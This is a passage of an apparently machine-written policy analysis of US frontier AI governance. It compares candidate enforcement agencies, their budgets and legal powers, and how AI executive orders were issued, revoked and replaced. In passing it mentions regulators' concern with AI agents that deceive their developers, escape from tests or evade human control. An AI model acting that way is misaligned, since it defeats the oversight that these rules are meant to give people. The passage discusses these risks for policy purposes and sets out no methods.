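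Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but acknowledged that this could change with more capable systems. Foreign competition makes it harder to decide whether to allow an open release. An American standard might stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, but people could still download its weights. The safety gain from refusing an American release therefore depends on how much more capable the American model is than the Chinese one.

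## Which agency is given the power

Most of the federal bills would give these powers to the Commerce Department, which already contains CAISI and the export-control bureau BIS. Others would give them to Homeland Security, the Energy Department or a new agency. A strict law will achieve little if the agency enforcing it cannot test a model, or if the agency's leaders mainly want the industry to grow.

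### What each instrument needs

To enforce a design requirement, an agency needs engineers who can write a testable rule, and a place to run the test. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, has crash-test dummies and barriers. An agency enforcing a shutdown rule would need people who understand data centres, and access to a developer's live systems for shutdown drills. The agency would do most of this work when writing the rule and at each inspection, so a small expert team could manage it.

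A licensing agency has to decide every application by a deadline. It needs case officers, specialists to check the evidence, lawyers to write reasons that will survive a legal challenge, and an appeal body separate from the officials who made the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each submitted four models a year and each review occupied ten people for three months, the 20 reviews, spread evenly over the year, would need 50 staff. At $400,000 a person, including overheads, the staff would cost $20 million a year, excluding computing.

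Applications will arrive in clusters, because competitors often release models within weeks of one another. Fifty staff make five teams, so a sixth application could wait up to three months. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay to a model worth $10 billion a year cost almost $2.5 billion. A spare team would cost $4 million a year, so paying for staff who are sometimes idle would be much cheaper than delaying such a model.

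Liability needs little beyond the courts. Victims hire their own lawyers and experts. A government that wants to sue needs prosecutors who can hire them too, but it does not need a permanent testing laboratory. In either case, someone must have kept records of what the model did.

### The candidates compared

No American body combines strong legal powers over developers with a large staff that knows how to test frontier models.

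| Body | Legal power over AI developers now | Technical staff | Annual budget | Independence | Conflicting missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Small team that tests frontier models | About $10 million | Inside Commerce; reports informally to the White House | Promotes American AI |
| BIS | Can require export licences by letter | Licensing officers, engineers and export agents | About $190 million in 2025 | Inside Commerce | Its department also promotes exports |
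| Homeland Security and CISA | Few binding powers over software companies | Network defenders; CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 | About $3 billion for CISA in 2025 | Under a cabinet secretary | CISA relies on companies to share information voluntarily |
| Energy Department | None specific to AI | Over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers in 17 laboratories | About $50 billion for the whole department | Under a cabinet secretary | Develops AI in partnership with the companies it would test |
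| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can act against unfair or deceptive conduct | Mostly lawyers and economists | About $425 million in 2025 | President can dismiss its commissioners | Few |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | None over ordinary companies | Large; numbers classified | Classified | Inside the Defense Department | Spies through software flaws as well as helping to fix them |
| New independent agency | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | Whatever Congress grants | President could probably dismiss its leaders | Depends on the law |
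| State attorneys general | State safety, consumer and nuisance laws | Lawyers, who hire experts for a case | Varies | Outside the president's control; most are elected | May gain votes by suing unpopular companies |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test models, order recalls and impose fines through the Commission | About 40 of 145 staff work on safety | €46.5 million in 2025 | Part of the European Commission | Also promotes AI |

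The practical argument for the Commerce Department is that it houses both BIS and CAISI. During the June dispute with Anthropic, BIS had the legal power to restrict the models and CAISI had the people to test their safeguards. But BIS can act only on exports and similar transfers, so it would have had trouble stopping an American company from releasing a dangerous model only to Americans.

CISA knows how to defend networks and has some experience of judging safety plans. It ran a security programme for high-risk chemical plants, inspecting the plants and approving their plans, until Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023. Since then it has mostly advised companies rather than regulated them.

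The FTC already has power over nearly every AI company, because Section 5 of its founding act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do* suggests that a company promising governance it cannot demonstrate could face an unfairness claim. The FTC has also made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The law also doesn't specify how safe a model should be, so the FTC is better placed to punish broken safety promises than to decide what developers should promise.

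### Which body each proposal picks

| Proposal | Body | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, with CISA writing the rule | Order shutdowns |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Test models and recommend permanent oversight |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | License private verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Set standards, test models and block dangerous ones |
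| MONITOR Act | New regulator inside Commerce | Run evaluations and approve releases |
| Cantwell's framework | The standards institute NIST | Write binding safety standards |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Issue permits |

Sponsors usually explain why the government needs a power more clearly than why a particular department should have it. Lieu said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the federal government must have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Congress could meet that need just as well by giving the authority to Commerce. Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted three months earlier, has a section on CAISI in its part on standards and testing. CAISI could reasonably test models while CISA, which already works with the operators of power grids and hospitals, prepares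 for emergencies.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the power to the Energy Department. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the department's testing programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards with at least the skill expected of real attackers, and would give the developer a formal report.

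The bill prohibits developers from releasing a model without taking part in testing, with a fine of at least $1 million a day and no stated maximum. But it creates a duty to be tested rather than a licence, because the model does not have to pass. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model with terrible results. The bill reaches further than most licensing proposals in one respect, because the duty to take part can begin when a developer prepares a training run. Under the bill, the department could have asked to examine a prototype like the one OpenAI was using internally in July 2026, if it was above the threshold.

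*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) says the programme would "ensure real transparency". The bill says Congress needs test data before it decides how to regulate. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing and a new agency, and then update the recommendation every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

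Neither statement explains the choice of department, but the bill calls for classified testing, and the Energy Department has the people and buildings for it. The U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act*, a separate bill, puts the staff of the department's 17 national laboratories at over 40,000. Some of them design nuclear weapons, so they can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is dangerous. Few people at an AI company are allowed to know enough to do that. It is less clear that the laboratories have an advantage in testing whether an agent will deceive its developer.

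Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026 that would give the job of writing standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory that contains CAISI. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the standards would be measurable and would apply to systems that could cause catastrophic harm. No covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The standards would address cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control, AI that improves itself and agents that escape from tests. Open models would have specialised standards.

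Cantwell argues that America can stay ahead by making its systems safer as well as more capable, and she wants federal experts to define what counts as safe. Government AI standards have some Republican support. In February, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn joined Cantwell and another Democrat on a standards bill (U.S. Senate, 2026).

NIST is good at measurement but has no tradition of enforcement. Companies discuss their weaknesses with it partly because it cannot fine them, and they might be less open if its standards decided whether they could sell a product. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* suggests a way to avoid this, in which a designated government body would issue licences, approved auditors would inspect the models, and NIST or a similar neutral agency would write only the standards.

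### Staff and money at CAISI and the EU AI Office

CAISI is very small for the work these bills would give it. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each employee cost $400,000, that would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

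CAISI's budget may grow. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists a current budget of $11 million and a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. That would just cover the 20 licence reviews in the example above, with nothing left for standards, research or emergencies. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many top technical experts the centre could hire. Even $100 million would be a tenth of the $1 billion that one effective review was worth in the earlier example.

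The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. A developer might reasonably hesitate to plan its releases around an agency with such unstable leadership.

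The EU AI Office has more staff and much stronger powers, but it also has a broader remit. It has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press for *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Counts of those who supervise the most capable models vary. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. In July, Stan (2026) counted 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If 35 people concentrated on five developers, there would be seven officials for each developer.

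Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's budget at €46.5 million in 2025, less than half of the £100 million Britain's institute started with, and found that at least two of the office's staff had left for that institute. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), makes up for some of the shortage, but a panel member with another job cannot follow a developer from day to day. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

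Even a small office can make companies do some of its work if it has legal powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. A provider that refuses to answer or withholds access to its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is about thirty times CAISI's annual budget.

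If a provider offers during discussions with the office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic made similar promises to the Commerce Department in June, but the department could enforce them only by threatening another export order.

Critics in Brussels still think the office has been too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who had tried to save the AI liability directive, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. More staff would not solve every problem, because the act's exemption for testing before release may put some of the most worrying incidents outside the office's authority.

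### Promoting and policing the same industry

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The commission paid for reactor research, urged electricity companies to build plants and then decided whether the plants were safe enough to license. A strict decision could therefore make the commission's own programme look like a failure. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's reactor specialists testified that they had doubts about emergency cooling systems that the commission was treating as adequate.

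The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and promotion went to an agency that Congress folded into the Energy Department three years later. So Hawley and Blumenthal would assign AI testing to the department that inherited the commission's research and promotion work.

The split did not immediately change how regulators thought. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new commission, which had inherited much of the old agency's staff. The government had made the split partly for safety and partly because it wanted a stronger energy research agency after the 1973 oil crisis. Japan is a clearer warning against keeping promotion and regulation together. Before the Fukushima accident, its nuclear safety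 agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government moved safety regulation to a separate body.

The Commerce Department has a similar conflict. NIST's plan for the extra $17 million at CAISI lists faster innovation, "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors as goals. An official with those goals would find it hard to refuse permission for the best American model in the same month that a Chinese rival was released. The EU also combines promotion and regulation, since its AI Office supports AI research and adoption as well as enforcing the AI Act.

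There are reasonable arguments for having one agency both promote an industry and regulate its safety. People who help to build an industry understand its technology, and companies tell them things they would hide from an enforcement agency. An agency responsible only for safety gets no credit for useful products, so it may delay too many of them. Congress evidently thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was delaying too much when it ordered a new mission statement in 2024.

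The conflict matters most in the final decision to license or block a model. A tester with a promotional mission does less damage if outsiders can repeat its work. Congress could leave testing and standards at CAISI and give the decision to officials outside Commerce, which would keep most of the expertise and remove the worst of the conflict. The split would also add a handover between agencies, so an emergency order would need a faster route.

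### When intelligence agencies do the testing

When an agency tests models in secret, outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter of 26 June from Senator Budd's office (2026). The office also mentioned reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped by November.

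Some secrecy is sensible. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes them, and a good test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may contain secrets. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computers that no private company can match. The NSA also knows more than almost anyone about how foreign governments attack American networks.

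Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepts all this but wants CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA and to publish where possible. CAISI's earlier reports described security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses decide whether to use them. Researchers also build on published tests. If the government publishes nothing, a hospital choosing a model has only the developer's account of the model's safety, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials treat companies alike.

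The NSA has a further conflict of interest, because it collects foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws and so sometimes has a reason to keep a flaw secret. In 2017 criminals and foreign governments used one of its stolen hacking tools in attacks that disrupted hospitals and shipping companies around the world. A model that finds software flaws quickly would be dangerous to the public, but it would also be valuable to the NSA, which would be judging it.

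Officials could publish the kind of danger they tested for, the standard they applied and whether the model met it, and show the details only to the developer and, if there is a dispute, a judge. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does this in part, because its tests are classified but the developer receives a report. Anthropic received no such details with the June letter, which made it hard for the company to fix the weakness or contest the decision.

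### Who interprets the law

For 40 years, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. If Congress has expressly left a choice to an agency, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

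The kill-switch bill would expressly let CISA define which companies and systems it covers, so courts would probably give CISA considerable discretion in defining them. It would not let CISA define "other structured testing", a phrase the bill uses to exclude some incidents. If OpenAI argued that the attack on Hugging Face fell within that exclusion, a judge would decide the question without deferring to Homeland Security.

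Vague laws are therefore riskier than they used to be for an agency dealing with a new technology. Congress can reduce the risk by saying which terms the agency may define and update. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, the Energy Secretary could only propose a new definition of the compute threshold, and Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

BIS is less exposed to *Loper Bright* because the Court based that decision on the general statute governing judicial review, and Congress has largely exempted export controls from that statute. A company would still find it hard to challenge BIS over whether using a model counts as an export. That makes BIS convenient for an administration that wants to act quickly, but being hard to challenge is a poor reason to make BIS the permanent licensing authority.

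### Whether an agency can be independent of the president

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for a serious reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the FTC in 1935, but overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that an agency uses the president's executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them, so the president must be able to dismiss its leaders.

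A new AI licensing commission would almost certainly do at least one of those things. On the same day, the Court allowed protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, but it relied on that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. If Congress created the independent oversight body that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, the president could now probably replace its leaders at will.

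Congress can still adopt weaker protections by requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. If an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party could not make a decision alone. But if a president dismissed two members and nominated no replacements, the commission could not act at all.

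If developers need a licence, a paralysed commission would stop every new release, and the companies themselves would press the president to fill the seats. If the commission can only block releases, paralysis would let every model through, and the companies might be content with that. A voting rule designed to protect the commission's independence is therefore safer with licensing, though a legislature worried about needless delay might prefer to combine it with a blocking power.

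CAISI never had formal protection, and its ties to the White House have grown closer. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to detect any softening because CAISI is no longer publishing.

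If Congress sets national standards, it can let state attorneys general enforce them in court, as the June draft proposed. The president cannot dismiss them, so they could still sue a developer that broke the rules even if a president had told federal officials not to act. State lawyers could not replace federal testers, however, and the 50 offices might interpret the same standard differently.

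## How executive orders on AI safety are revised and withdrawn

A president needs only to sign an order to change the instructions of agencies whose heads the president can dismiss. Joe Biden signed the first major American order on AI safety in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025, and about 16 months later signed an order that brought back some of the same tasks. How hard it was to undo the agencies' work under Biden's order depended on the legal form of that work.

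### What it takes to undo each kind of directive

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, and does not have to hold a hearing or give a reason. But revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. If a department has issued a rule or signed an agreement, officials have to undo that separately.

Guidance is easy to replace. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells agencies by memo how to manage their own use of AI, and it can withdraw one memo by issuing another. Courts occasionally require more than a new memo. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked officials from ending a programme for young immigrants by memo, because they had not properly considered the people who relied on the programme. A company would struggle to argue that it had relied in the same way on a memo about how agencies buy and run software.

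A final rule is harder to remove than an executive order. The agency must normally publish its plan to repeal the rule, consider comments and give reasons that a court will accept. The car safety regulator NHTSA had required automatic belts or airbags in new cars, but it dropped the requirement in 1981 because carmakers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the repeal was arbitrary, since the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. That ruling led to the 1984 rule on automatic protection. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) later made changes of policy somewhat easier. An agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

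Export controls are the important exception for AI, because Congress has exempted them from most of these procedures.

| Directive | How the government withdraws it | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president signs a revocation | No |
| Guidance memo | The office issues a new memo | Rarely |
| Proposed rule | The agency stops work on it | No |
| Final rule | Notice, comments and a new final rule | Yes |
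| Export-control rule or letter | BIS issues a new rule or letter | Mostly not |
| Voluntary agreement | Both sides agree to change it; either can usually leave | No |
| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | No |

An administration can also stop enforcing a rule without going through the procedures for repealing it. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally refused to make an agency bring enforcement cases, so a rule can stay in place but lose much of its effect.

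### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from civil rights to immigration, and most of it instructed agencies. It imposed its main compulsory duties on AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence.

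The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests.

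Until Commerce could write a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

This was a process requirement. A company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day.

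### What happened to each part

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Order 14110. Three days later he signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or cancel any that conflicted with the aim of American "dominance" in AI. OMB had 60 days to revise its memos.

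The reports to Commerce began in early 2024 and lost their legal basis as soon as the order was revoked. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could demand the same reports with a new order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. California's SB 53 partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models.

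**The proposed reporting rule** was dropped just as easily. In September 2024 BIS had proposed turning Commerce's requests into a regular system of quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months. BIS had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and Trump froze unfinished rules across the government on his first day. A proposal binds nobody, so officials did not have to defend dropping it. A final rule would have been harder to remove. The Defense Production Act itself requires at least 30 days for public comment, and a company or advocacy group might have asked a court to review the reasons for the repeal. But the new administration could still have stopped enforcing the rule while it worked on the repeal.

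**OMB's memo M-24-10**, issued in March 2024, covered the government's own use of AI. It required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI, and test and monitor systems that affected people's safety or rights. OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept the AI officers and the lists. The new memo also kept a set of minimum safeguards, now for "high-impact" systems, and gave agencies a year to comply with them. It dropped specific duties on discrimination and on letting people opt out of AI decisions.

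So much survived partly because of Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and to update it regularly, and another statute requires the lists. Trump could change the memo's requirements, but OMB could not lawfully have left agencies without any guidance.

The AI Safety Institute continued under another name after Biden's executive order was revoked. His commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had announced it as part of NIST, the standards laboratory, two days after the order. The order directed NIST to develop guidelines for testing models but did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not close it. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and these did not depend on the order either.

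The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government and would test American and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The old institute had already been doing much of this work. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more work evaluating frontier models. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026, CAISI tested the safeguards that helped to end the dispute.

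**Standards for screening synthetic DNA** survived the revocation of Order 14110. The order had asked the White House science office to write them for companies that sell made-to-order genetic material, so that the companies would check customers' requests for dangerous sequences. Federal research funders were to make their grant holders buy only from companies that followed the standards. In May 2025, Trump signed a separate order giving the science office 90 days to revise or replace them, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Researchers and suppliers could hardly tell which rules to prepare for, which was arguably worse for safety than having either the old standards or new ones.

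| Part of Order 14110 | Legal form in January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models | Demands under the Defense Production Act | Lost their basis on 20 January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | Proposed rule | Never became final |
| M-24-10 | OMB guidance | M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and kept much of its structure |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within NIST | Became CAISI in June 2025 and went on testing models |
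| DNA screening | Standards tied to research grants | A new order in May 2025 called for a revision |

The 10²⁶-operation threshold in Biden's order also outlasted it, and the state laws on frontier models use the same figure. The order had presented the threshold as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could properly define which models were dangerous.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in its last full week. This BIS regulation controlled exports of advanced AI chips to almost every country, with the lightest restrictions for 18 close allies and quantity limits for most others. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models to most of the world, again using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but exempted models with published weights.

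The rule took effect immediately, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. BIS said it would issue the formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule later. The announcement itself freed exporters from the rule in practice, because BIS had publicly promised not to enforce it.

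In the airbag case, NHTSA spent years in court over a repeal it had explained at length, whereas BIS withdrew a much larger policy with a press release. Biden's officials had relied on the same exemption to put the rule into effect without first asking for comments. An administration may choose export controls because it can adopt them quickly, but its successor can withdraw them just as quickly.

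The withdrawal also meant that by June 2026 the published control on model weights had no practical force, so Lutnick had to use a private letter to restrict Anthropic's models. The rule would not have settled that dispute, because it controlled the weights and Anthropic's customers received only the models' answers. But it would at least have given companies a published definition of which models the government considered sensitive.

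### From a cancelled signing to Order 14409

By May 2026 the White House was preparing an order under which officials would examine the most capable models before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May. Accounts of the draft describe a 90-day review but differ on whether developers would have had to take part.

A president cannot create a licensing requirement just by signing an order, so a compulsory review would have needed support from a statute such as the Defense Production Act. This is only weak evidence that the review was voluntary, because a draft can easily include requirements that the law doesn't allow. Trump signed a milder text 12 days later.

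Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government may choose together. The public release comes after this limited one.

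The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks resemble those in Order 14110. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
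| Which models | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who receives the information | Commerce | Mainly the Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Access before release | Not required | Up to 30 days |
| Legal power over developers | Defense Production Act | None |

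The newer order has less legal force than Biden's, but unlike Biden's it calls for officials to examine the model itself instead of reading the company's account of its own tests. A threshold based on measured ability should also catch a small model that is good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether a classified threshold applies to it, and the order does not address models whose main danger is biological.

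Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later Commerce sent Anthropic a letter telling it to apply for a licence. Section 3(c) did not rule this out, because it governs only how to read Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued for a breach of the order even if the letter had broken it. Section 3(c) is therefore a statement of policy and gives developers no protection they can enforce.

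Another weakness is that the order depends on funds Congress has already provided. It created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for it. The Service also warned that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

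On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, which officials had reportedly finished in August. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the process for reviewing frontier systems "must be public". When BIS proposed its reporting rule in 2024, anyone could read the draft and send comments. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the 2026 framework contains the right questions, or notice if officials change it.

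### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The pact has no legal penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

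Biden had begun in much the same way. In July 2023 he announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments, including outside testing of models before release. His executive order followed three months later. Amazon and Microsoft made those commitments but did not sign Trump's accord.

Trump signed another order the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It has little to do with safety but shows what an order can and cannot do. Trump could change the government's official vocabulary immediately, but existing legal definitions stayed the same, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and Trump asked Congress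 to put the term into law. Some agencies within the executive branch were still writing "AI" more than two months later, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This slow compliance suggests that a president cannot assume agencies will promptly carry out an order to test models.

A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is one of three vice chairs. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter in mid-October. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported a 120-day deadline, which would fall on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

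The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

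The companies will therefore have auditors a full year before Illinois starts requiring annual audits in January 2028. But that earlier deadline is only for hiring them. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the pledges remain voluntary. Unlike in Illinois, a company could also keep all its promises without the public learning anything about its models.

The pledges could still have some legal force, because the FTC or a state attorney general might treat a promised audit that never happens as deception. The states could act even if the president lost interest in the accord, but they would have to show that a company had broken a definite promise. That would be hard to do when each company writes its own "minimum internal standards."

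### What predicts survival

The evidence comes mostly from one change of president and a handful of policies, so any pattern is tentative. The clearest pattern is that policies lasted better when Congress had provided for them. The law required OMB to keep issuing guidance, and CAISI had an established place in NIST and funding from Congress. The reports to Commerce also had a basis in statute, but the statute only allowed them, and they stopped at once.

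Usefulness to the next administration probably mattered as much, because an office is safer when its work can serve different political aims. Trump's officials disliked the word "safety", but they wanted to know whether American models could help foreign enemies and how good Chinese models were, and the institute could tell them. They had less use for duties on discrimination, which OMB dropped from its memo while keeping the rest of the structure.

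A policy is also more likely to last if someone outside the federal government adopts it. The 10²⁶ threshold is now in three state laws, and a president would need Congress or a court to remove it. The audits under the September accord will also be more secure once Illinois requires them. No statute requires the voluntary review under Order 14409, and outsiders cannot copy its framework because it is unpublished. The next president could end the review in January 2029 without telling anyone what it contained. The NSA's tests of hacking ability have better prospects, because any president would want the results.

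Completing the formal procedure for a rule may protect it less than lawyers would expect. The proposed reporting rule failed partly because BIS had not finished it, but the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had finished, lasted only four months. No AI safety rule has yet gone through full notice and comment and then faced a hostile administration.

### The case for and against governing by order

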